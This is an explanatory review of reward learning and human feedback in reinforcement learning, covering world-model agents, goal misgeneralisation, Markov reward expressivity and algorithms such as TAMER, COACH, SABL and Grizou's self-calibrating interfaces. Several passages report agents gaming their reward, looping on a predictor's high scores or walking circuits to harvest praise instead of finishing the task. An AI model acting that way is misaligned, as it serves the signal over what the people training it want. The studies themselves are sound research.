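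In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play without letting it interact with the game during training. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to predict actions and rewards. Finally, it practised inside its own model, where the reward predictor scored the imagined play and a separate value function estimated the discounted total of future rewards. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond, and no earlier agent had found one after learning only from recordings.

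This is strong evidence that an agent can act on a learned reward function for a long time without receiving any reward. But it provides little evidence about unspecified tasks, because the researchers defined 20 tasks, labelled the recordings with their rewards, and told the agent which task to pursue.

Practising on predicted rewards also makes errors in the predictor matter more. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that, for smooth deterministic environments, an error of at most ε in each predicted reward can change a policy's total reward by up to ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, the same as the reward for a mug in the sink. This is a worst case, and the median gap in their 525 test configurations, which also included errors in the environment model, was about one sixty-fifth of the full bound. They also show that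 random reward errors that average to zero slow the policy's training but do not bias it. Systematic errors do bias it, and more imagined practice doesn't correct this.

A second problem is that the states in a long imagined sequence can drift away from the real ones, even when the predictor is accurate for every single step (*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, 2026). A planner may then prefer a plan only because the model is wrong about it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such misleading preferences are essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large set of policies to choose from, but it also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid a milder version of the problem. Short horizons seem to help. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent planned only a few steps ahead and replanned after each one, and its predicted totals were close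 to the actual totals on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

### An agent that internalises its caregiver's rewards

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, asked what happens when the sender of the reward leaves. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles, all placed at random. It can turn on the spot or go forward, and each move forward incurs a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver sends a reward of 0.4 when the agent reaches the green square, and there is no other reward. Each episode lasts 20 steps.

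A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to go to the square, but after the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes, its performance soon fell to zero. The learning still worked correctly. Without the caregiver's 0.4, every step forward brings only a penalty, so an agent that maximises the signal does best by turning on the spot.

The second agent had an extra network, the *internal social reward* model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict her reward from the state and action by minimising squared error. Most moves earn no social reward, so the researchers balanced the training batches to stop the network from simply predicting zero. After she left, its predictions replaced her rewards. The agent's utility was

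U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the predicted reward. P is 1 when she is there and 0 when she isn't. This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed, averaged over ten training runs.

The forum post *Reward Function Design* illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose seeing a big spider gives a negative reward, but knowing that one is nearby does not. A learner may avoid hidden spiders for a while because they resemble visible ones, but it eventually learns from the missing penalty that they are harmless. If the resemblance affects the reward itself, the learner continues to receive a penalty and keeps avoiding them. Likewise, the standard agent kept its habits when the caregiver was absent only until the missing rewards corrected them. The second agent's reward function also carried over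 to the caregiver's absence, so the agent continued to receive rewards for its habits.

The predictor also let the agent keep learning in a new setting without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and a caregiver, then gave them 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and no caregiver. They measured how much reward the caregiver would have given in 100 new episodes. The agent with the predictor did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning after the first phase (p < 0.05), and not significantly worse than one that still received the real rewards (p = 0.32). Results were similar on a few hand-made grids (p < 0.001 and p = 0.27). With only ten runs per agent, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the predictor was as good as the caregiver.

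A reward predictor can generalise where a policy fails because recognising the green square is easier than finding a way around the obstacles. The experiment is a limited test, though, because the extra obstacles changed the route but not how the goal looked. The agent never had to decide what the caregiver would have wanted in a situation where her past rewards were consistent with two answers.

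The predictor also needs enough data. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut its test error by about a factor of ten. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent reached fewer squares after the caregiver left, even as its internal reward rose. In what they call reward hacking, the agent had found loops that the predictor scored highly but that never led to the square.

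In a final test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached the square. A boulder blocked that player's path, so the agent had to pick it up and move it away. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the standard agent stopped helping, while the one with the internal model kept helping. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a human caregiver might well have sent the reward as soon as the boulder was out of the way, in which case their agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal.

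### The right rewards and the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

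The agent often picked up the coin by accident, so raw scores are misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) later repeated the experiment, and a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent's value function on 950 images. Its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the final wall permeable, the value function gave its highest output just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 trials where it got that far. The policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals from the same rewards.

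The coin and the end of the level pose the same problem as the mug and the bare table, and the remedy is the same. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. But a designer who doesn't know the task has no reason to vary the coin's position rather than, say, the colour of the monsters.

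An agent can also tie reward to the wrong feature when the two features don't always coincide. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, while chests were plentiful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for, as if the reward had been for collecting keys.

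*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the general result as a lemma. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but differ sharply elsewhere, a training method that guarantees only good performance in training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. The lemma doesn't establish which goal an agent will learn.

Brown and Young (2026) studied that question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, some on one object and others on two in turn. Then they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new, and recorded which it went to first. A single score for each object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

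Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze. After training on a yellow line, their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that one kind of feature will always matter more.

Brown and Young's model of these preferences resembles the fitting of weights in the flat. Training raises the value of the rewarded object, and each feature gets a share of the increase proportional to the square of how strongly the network responds to it. In the flat, two features of equal strength each got 0.5. If the network responded twice as strongly to "mug in the sink" as to "bare table", the shares would be 0.8 and 0.2. The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters for 298 agents, and when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with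 one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second, and a feature that both goals shared kept them from learning much about the new goal. A robot that had worked for a previous owner might therefore interpret a new owner's numerical feedback partly in terms of its old task. The evidence comes from small mazes, one type of network and one training run per agent. The order of the training stages also mattered less than these examples suggest, since a version of the model that ignored it did almost as well.

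### Tasks that no reward over single states can express

More varied training can separate the mug from the bare table, but some tasks have no correct reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state, or at most also on the action and the next state. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events, and show that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

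One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. In household terms, suppose the robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and vacuums or mops on each visit. The owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, and doesn't mind which is which. The state records only which room the robot is in. Let vacuuming and mopping earn a and b in the kitchen, and c and d in the hall. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c per round, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the unacceptable policies can't both earn less than the acceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting doesn't help, because it only changes how much each room counts.

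Now suppose the owner sends +1 after a round she likes and −1 after one she doesn't, and the robot tries all four policies equally often. Each action in each room then earns +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the function with the smallest squared error predicts 0 everywhere. The robot could easily conclude that the owner presses buttons at random. Adding a feature that records what the robot did in the previous room solves this, because the function can then easily express a reward for doing something different.

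Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a fully described environment, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* they applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples. A designer who knows the task can use the algorithm to check whether the state leaves something out, but a robot still inferring the task cannot, because the task is one of the inputs.

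They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any single function that works in all of them. Even if the robot has learned a reward function that expresses the owner's task perfectly in her flat, that function may fail to do so in another flat.

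## Rewards from a teacher: incentive or message

In most of the examples so far, the owner has scored the state of the flat. People who train a dog or praise a child often comment instead on what the learner has just done. A dog can treat "good dog" as something pleasant to get more of, or as a statement that its last step was right. A robot can read +1 in either way, and the difference affects its behaviour once a task takes several steps.

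### Two learners for the same praise

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, set out a learner for each reading. The *reward-maximising* learner treats the teacher's feedback f as a quantity to collect. It gives action a in state s the value

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max_π E_π[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

and picks the action with the highest value. E_π is the average over what happens if the learner follows policy π from then on. This is the constitutive reading, with a person as the source of the reward.

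The *action-signalling* learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π*, which gives the correct action for every state. It treats each piece of feedback as evidence about that policy:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

For each available action, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it and takes the action with the largest total. This is an evidential learner, but it infers a hidden policy instead of a hidden reward function. The method also differs from learning by demonstration, because the learner acts and the teacher gives feedback.

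The likelihood states how the learner expects the teacher to respond. On a scale from −1 to 1, Ho and colleagues used

P(f | correct action) = 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) and P(f | incorrect action) = 1/(1 + e^(2f))

Feedback of +1 therefore multiplies the odds that the action was correct by e², or about 7.4. Feedback of 0.5 multiplies them by 2.7, and feedback of 0 leaves them unchanged.

If the task is a single choice, such as which of two levers to press, both learners end up doing the same thing. Ho and colleagues therefore needed a task with several steps to tell which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

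### A dog on a garden path

Their task takes place on a three-by-three grid. A dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach the house at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the dog must stay out of the garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The day ends when the dog enters the house.

Suppose the owner gives +1 for every step along the path towards the house and nothing for a step back, and γ is 0.9. The dog is on the last tile before the house. Going in earns 1, and then the day is over. Stepping back earns 0, but the next step forward earns 1, and the dog can repeat this for as long as it likes:

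0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

A reward-maximising dog therefore turns round at the door and walks back and forth. Measured from the start, this plan is worth 6.16, while going straight home is worth 3.44.

The dog is exploiting a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of steps that returns to where it began and has a positive total reward. Ho and colleagues prove that if such a cycle is worth more to the learner than the target policy, no reward-maximising learner will settle on the target policy while the teacher's feedback rule stays the same.

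Punishment can break the cycle, but only if the owner gets the amounts right. A penalty of more than 0.71 for each step back makes going home the better choice. But if she gives −1 for every wrong step and +1 for every right one, including the step out of the garden, the dog can go down into the garden (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1) and right (+1), and return to the same tile with a net reward of 2. Repeating this loop is worth 4.18, compared with 1 for going home.

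The action-signalling dog avoids this problem. On the last tile it can go right, left or down, and before any feedback each move is equally likely to be correct. A single +1 for going right raises the probability that right is correct from one in three to 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.96. Once the dog knows that a step is correct, it gains nothing by going back for the same feedback, so it walks to the house.

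This learner has trouble with an owner who rewards only the final step into the house. A reward-maximising dog that has found the house will go straight there, because discounting makes a later reward worth less. The action-signalling dog learns only that the last step was correct, and has little evidence about how to get that far.

### How people teach

People who expected a learner to collect rewards would avoid creating positive cycles. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for cycles in the feedback people give. They recruited 40 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the responses of 39. Each participant watched 24 virtual dogs make one move each, which covered every possible step on the grid. After each move, the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few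 treats (+1).

Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. Participants had also judged whether a dog would accept mixtures of punishment and reward, such as two scoldings followed by four praises, so the count doesn't depend on the researchers' view of how much praise makes up for a scolding. A six-step loop through the garden earned the dog +1.20 on average.

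The mixed scale might have confused people, because a shock and a biscuit are typical incentives while scolding and praise are typical messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could use only physical feedback and half only verbal. Almost the same number of people produced cycles in each group, 36 and 35 out of 40.

However, only 15 of the original 39 participants closely followed the pattern of rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, and the other eight fell into smaller groups. An action-signalling learner would misread some of the praise from these 16, because they seem to have been commenting on the tile instead of the move. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, found only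 one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

Teachers might remove the cycles later, as the learner improves. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight days. The dog followed a script that made it improve whatever the participants did, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop, which still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the total fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Rewards for the correct steps on the path had shrunk but were still clearly positive.

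The longer version is the weakest part of the case for communication, because it suggests that patient teachers may eventually remove at least the longest cycle. But a learner that really maximised reward would have had a week and a half to find that cycle, and the experiment did not test the shorter cycles.

The strongest evidence comes from 540 people who trained learners that responded to them. Each participant trained one of six algorithms, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling, for ten days of up to ten steps each. In one version the learner was a dog that moved at random a fifth of the time, in another it was a dog that never moved at random, and in a third it was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

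Participants could teach every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably completed the task. The maximisers collected praise on the path and did not enter the house. They could learn the task, because a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished steps backward or into the garden taught all six algorithms. Participants did not reduce their praise for learners that were exploiting it. With the randomly moving dogs, they even gave slightly more praise to the maximisers that planned ahead, which are the quickest to find a cycle.

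These results all come from one small map with imaginary pupils, so they are weak evidence of how real dogs and children interpret praise. But they do give a robot designer good reason to expect positive cycles in an ordinary owner's feedback, even after the robot has started to walk in circles.

### What a message can carry

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that praise works best when the learner treats it as information about the value of an action. In their example, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences, and then stops reading his work. We would expect Allen to keep writing that way. If he did it only for the praise, the habit should fade, just as the standard agent in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid stopped going to the green square.

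They distinguish two things a learner can take from a teacher. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys may be telling her that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends. They call this *value feedback*. Or he may hope that she will come to find sharing rewarding in itself, which they call *reward update*. In both cases she can keep sharing when he is not there.

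When the household robot ties rewards to states, it needs to distinguish value feedback from reward updates. If it mistakes value feedback for a reward update, it treats a step toward the goal as a goal in itself, like the robot that opened an empty dishwasher.

A learner can also use value feedback to draw conclusions about steps the teacher never commented on. In another of their examples, a mother scolds a toddler for climbing on a chair. From the chair he could reach the counter, where there is a butcher's knife that he sees as a shiny object. If the scolding is value feedback, it counts against his whole plan, and he can infer that he should leave the shiny object alone. If it is only a penalty for climbing on the chair, he has no reason to avoid reaching the counter some other way.

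*Social is special* is a theoretical paper. Its evidence that people can make these inferences comes mostly from research on imitation and demonstration, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested the same abilities with praise and punishment.

*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on punishment. People expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the punished person could work out the message. An incentive account has difficulty explaining these expectations, because it predicts that a harmless punishment would not change behavior. However, the experiments measured people's expectations about punishment, which may differ from its actual effects.

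### Algorithms that model the trainer

Engineers had already run into the problem of cycles when they let people train software. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call it the "positive circuits" problem and trace it to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. It appears when the learner gives future rewards a lot of weight.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which avoids the problem by ignoring future rewards. TAMER learns a function that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. According to UT Austin, where the work began, this amounts to setting γ to 0. On the last tile of the garden path, TAMER predicts feedback of 1 for going in and 0 for stepping back, so it goes in.

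*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) states that TAMER assumes the trainer has a fixed internal function H(s, a), which gives −1, 0 or +1 for each action in each state. The survey also reports that Deep TAMER, a later version with a deep network, ended up performing a task better than its trainers. Trainers can therefore teach by recognising good actions that they could not carry out as well themselves.

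TAMER partly fits both readings. It treats feedback as a judgement on the latest action, but it chooses whichever action it predicts will bring the most reward from the trainer. Because it ignores future reward, if the owner responds only when the mug reaches the sink, TAMER has no predicted reward to guide it through the earlier steps, except those close enough in time to share the credit.

The assumption that H is fixed is wrong for many trainers. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog for three rounds on a similar grid. In the first two rounds, the dog walked through the forbidden area, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 when it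 was an improvement on walking through the forbidden area, −18.3 when the dog had taken the detour before, and −10.8 when it was a lapse from the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage function*:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from s. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose leaving the mug on the table is worth 0, putting it beside the sink 0.6, and putting it in the sink 1. If the robot nearly always leaves the mug on the table, putting it beside the sink has an advantage of about +0.6. Once the robot reliably puts the mug in the sink, putting it beside the sink has an advantage of −0.4. The advantage of putting it in the sink has by then dropped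 to about 0, which would explain why trainers stop praising a skill the learner has mastered.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f directly to adjust the parameters θ of the policy:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

The ∇ term gives the direction to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

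One of the researchers used a games controller to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. The demonstration is persuasive evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about ordinary users, because the trainer knew how the algorithm worked.

MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which praise makes TAMER worse. They taught the robot to stay still in front of a ball by sending many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove forward. If TAMER predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a single +1 would pull the prediction for staying towards 1, and soon below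 3. With COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the trainer's feedback reflects the target policy, the reward or the advantage. They propose a variant, E-COACH, and prove that it converges for all three. That guarantee is more useful than one for a single kind of teacher if the designer doesn't know how an owner will use the handset. But COACH adjusts only a policy and doesn't infer what the owner wants, so the robot has no reward function to replan with when its gripper breaks.

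### When silence is feedback

A learner may also get information from a trainer's lack of response. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), classified 227 trainers by when they responded. Most (125) usually rewarded correct actions and did nothing after incorrect ones. Another 93 usually responded to both, six mainly punished mistakes, and three rarely responded at all.

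Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), builds these habits into the likelihood. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action she considers correct, and with probability μ⁻ after one she considers incorrect. The probabilities of silence are then:

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

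For example, if a trainer mainly rewards, with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. Silence is about six times as likely after an incorrect action, so it is evidence that the action was wrong. If the trainer mainly punishes, the two values of μ are swapped and silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. If the trainer both rewards and punishes, with μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1, silence is equally likely after either action and the robot learns nothing from it.

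Loftin and colleagues tested SABL with people who taught an animated dog to chase rats approaching from twelve directions. The dog learned the complete policy in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. This version of SABL assumed that trainers are equally likely to respond to right and wrong actions, so it ignored silence, and its advantage must have come mainly from how it interpreted explicit feedback.

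A second algorithm, I-SABL, also infers the trainer's habits. In situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right, the learner can check how often the trainer stayed silent. In a separate study, I-SABL learned the complete policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Most of these participants had trained dogs before, and Loftin and colleagues suggest that such people are more likely to teach mainly by reward. Only 71 of 126 people in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second finished training at least one dog, so the results may not hold for less patient trainers.

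### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

Loftin and colleagues then measured how a wrong assumption about the teacher affects learning speed. A simulated trainer taught one of 192 possible tasks in a larger grid, each with a goal and a rule about which obstacles to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right policy.

| What the trainer does | SABL assumes responses to both | SABL assumes mainly reward | SABL assumes mainly punishment | I-SABL infers the habit |
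|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
| Mainly rewards | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs | 69 |
| Mainly punishes | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 | 76 |

Ignoring silence slowed the learner down, but taking it to mean the opposite of what the trainer intended usually prevented the learner from learning the task. A learner that expects punishment for mistakes treats silence after a mistake as approval. Learners that had to infer the trainer's feedback habit did almost as well as those that knew it in advance. However, the simulated trainers always followed one of the habits that I-SABL could consider.

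Real trainers may not stick to any of these habits for long. Suppose an owner mainly rewards, and the robot is 99% sure that the mug belongs in the sink. The robot now gets it right every evening, so she stops pressing the button, as the advantage function predicts. If the robot still applies the six-to-one rule, its confidence will drop to 72% after two silent evenings and 30% after three. SABL cannot represent a teacher whose silence means "wrong" at first and "as expected" later.

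The other models treat the same silence differently. A reward maximiser gradually lowers its estimate of the sink because the rewards have stopped. The action-signalling learner and COACH do not change their conclusions, and *Social is special* argues that a learner should respond this way when a teacher withdraws feedback. This protects what the robot has already learned, but if the owner never punishes, it also discards most of the evidence about mistakes.

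A teacher's praise can also depend on what she thinks of the learner. Ho and colleagues (2019) describe studies by the psychologist Meyer and others in which people took praise as a bad sign when they believed the teacher already knew how able they were. A likelihood that depends only on whether the action was correct cannot capture this effect.

A more cautious robot would keep probabilities over combinations of a task and a teaching habit, and update them with each response. I-SABL is a simple version of this. But two combinations can predict the same responses, just as two tasks can. If an owner never responds when the mug goes in the bin, she may approve and only punish mistakes, or disapprove and only reward correct actions. The robot can tell these cases apart only if it has seen how she responds to an action whose correctness it already knows. I-SABL gets that knowledge from explicit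 feedback, because it assumes that a positive response means approval.

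## Learning what an unknown feedback signal means

Suppose the owner has lost her handset and speaks a language the robot doesn't know. Unlike I-SABL, the robot can no longer recognise her approval. After each move she says either "dak" or "lum". One word means the move was correct and the other means it was wrong, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Under the constitutive reading, the robot has nothing to maximise, because neither word is a number. The evidential reading still applies, but the robot now has to infer both the task and what the words mean.

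If the robot knew the task, it could see which moves were correct and learn the words from them, but it is trying to use those words to learn the task. Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, compares the problem to learning chess from someone who speaks French when you know neither chess nor French.

Engineers usually solve this problem by calibrating the system. They give the machine a known task, record the person's signals, and train a program to recognise them. Another option is to give the robot a second source of information whose meaning is already known. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020), the robot has a predefined reward function or feedback with a known meaning. It can learn that a gesture means "turn left" because turning left leads to good results whenever the person makes that gesture. The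 household robot has no second source, because its designer didn't know the task and it receives only the owner's two words.

### Two goals and two unknown words

Grizou and his colleagues solve the problem by assuming that the person is consistent, meaning that she wants one thing and always uses a given signal to mean the same thing. For each candidate task, the robot labels every signal with the meaning it would have if that task were the right one. It then checks which task's labels make the signals most consistent.

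Suppose the robot stands at a junction, with the kitchen to its left, the bedroom to its right and a hall behind it. It knows that the owner wants it in one of the two rooms. It makes four moves and hears a word after each:

| Move | Word | Label if the task is "go to the kitchen" | Label if the task is "go to the bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, towards the kitchen | dak | correct | wrong |
| Right, back to the junction | lum | wrong | correct |
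| Down the hall, away from both rooms | lum | wrong | wrong |
| Up the hall, back to the junction | dak | correct | correct |

If the task is "kitchen", "dak" always means "correct" and "lum" always means "wrong", but if the task is "bedroom", each word has to mean both. The robot can measure this difference by hiding one word at a time and predicting it from the other three. If it assumes the task is "kitchen", it predicts all four words correctly. If it assumes "bedroom", it gets all four wrong, because the other move with the same label ("correct" or "wrong") always came with the other word.

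With only two words, the robot could also apply Bayes' rule to every combination of task and meaning. If the owner chooses the right word nine times in ten, the four moves favour "kitchen" by about 40 to 1. But a real signal, such as a recording of a voice or of brain activity, is usually a long list of numbers that never repeats exactly. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), found that the exact calculation then has no closed-form solution, even for simple models of the signal. Choosing the task and signal model with the highest likelihood is also prone to fail, because neighbouring goals share most of their labels.

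They therefore fit a separate classifier for each task. It consists of one bell-shaped distribution for the signals labelled "correct" and one for those labelled "wrong". Under the right task the two distributions lie apart, and under a wrong task they overlap. The score for a task, in a simplified version that Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, used later, is

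P(signals | task) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σ_l P(eᵢ | l, task, all other signals) × P(l | sᵢ, aᵢ, task)

Here eᵢ is the signal after action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and l is the label, either "correct" or "wrong". The first factor measures how well the classifier predicts a signal it didn't train on, as in the example with the hidden words. The second factor allows for the person's mistakes, with an assumed error rate of one in ten in the 2014 experiments.

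Once one task is clearly more likely than all the others, the robot treats it as the right one and carries it out. It can then label every past signal as that task implies. The robot learns the next task much faster because it starts with a classifier trained on those labels.

### Choosing moves that separate the tasks

A robot that already understood the words would test the two tasks by moving left or right, since the tasks label those moves differently. A robot that doesn't understand the words can't identify the task from these moves alone. The first two rows of the table fit "kitchen" if "dak" means "correct", but they fit "bedroom" equally well if "dak" means "wrong". Moves in the hall reveal that "dak" means "correct", but both tasks give those moves the same labels, so the robot needs both kinds of move to identify the task.

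Grizou and colleagues' planner looks for actions where the candidate tasks predict different signals. In simulations with recorded brain signals, an agent that always followed the most probable task never identified one within 400 steps. Planning to reduce uncertainty about the task alone also did poorly. Random moves did fairly well on a small open grid because they happened to provide evidence about both the task and the meaning of the signals.

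### Spoken words and brain signals

The first demonstration, in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (2013), used speech. A robot arm moved cubes around while a person with a particular arrangement in mind commented on each move. According to Grizou, the person could choose which words to use, even "dog" to approve of a move and "cat" to reject it. The quantitative tests ran in simulation with recorded words, so they give little evidence of how people behave when a robot visibly fails to understand them.

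When someone watches a machine make a mistake, their brain activity differs slightly from when it acts correctly, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the difference. Calibrating a program to recognise this difference normally takes 300 to 600 examples from each user. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014), Grizou and colleagues skipped this step. Four people watched a cursor on a five-by-five grid and mentally judged whether each move was right or wrong for reaching a target square. The program had 25 candidate tasks, one for each square. It found the right target in all 20 runs, after 85 moves on average and 157 at most. At one move every three seconds, the average run took just over four minutes to identify the target.

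The 2015 study by Iturrate and colleagues was a harder test, because the program had to find one target after another for 500 moves. Eight users took part. The table compares the results with a simulation that used the same users' signals but calibrated the program first:

| Average per user | No calibration (live) | Calibration first (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves before the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
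| Correct targets in 500 moves | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets in 500 moves | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Skipping calibration made the system faster but much less reliable, and nearly one in five of the targets it chose were wrong. A wrong target also does lasting damage, because the program then relabels its past signals to fit it. At least 90% of the labels were still right for every user, but the errors made the classifier noticeably worse for three of the eight users. Users also had to keep the same target in mind until the cursor reached it, because the method depends on signals that are consistent with a single target.

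### When opposite tasks fit equally well

Suppose there is no hall, only a straight corridor with the kitchen at the left end and the bedroom at the right. Every move towards one room is a move away from the other, so whatever the owner says, "kitchen" with one meaning of the words fits exactly as well as "bedroom" with the opposite meaning. Listening for longer doesn't resolve this *sign symmetry*, because each new word fits both explanations equally well.

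Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate fully symmetric tasks and suggest adding a "stop" action that is correct only at the target. Stopping halfway along the corridor is wrong under either task, so the next word the robot hears must mean "wrong". The robot can then tell the rooms apart. The cursor in the brain-signal experiments had such an action.

Iturrate and colleagues also used the fact that the brain's response to an error has, on average, more power than its response to a correct move. They raised the score of any task whose "wrong" signals were the stronger ones. The equivalent for the household robot would be knowing that people tend to say "wrong" more loudly. This works, but it requires telling the robot in advance part of what the signals mean.

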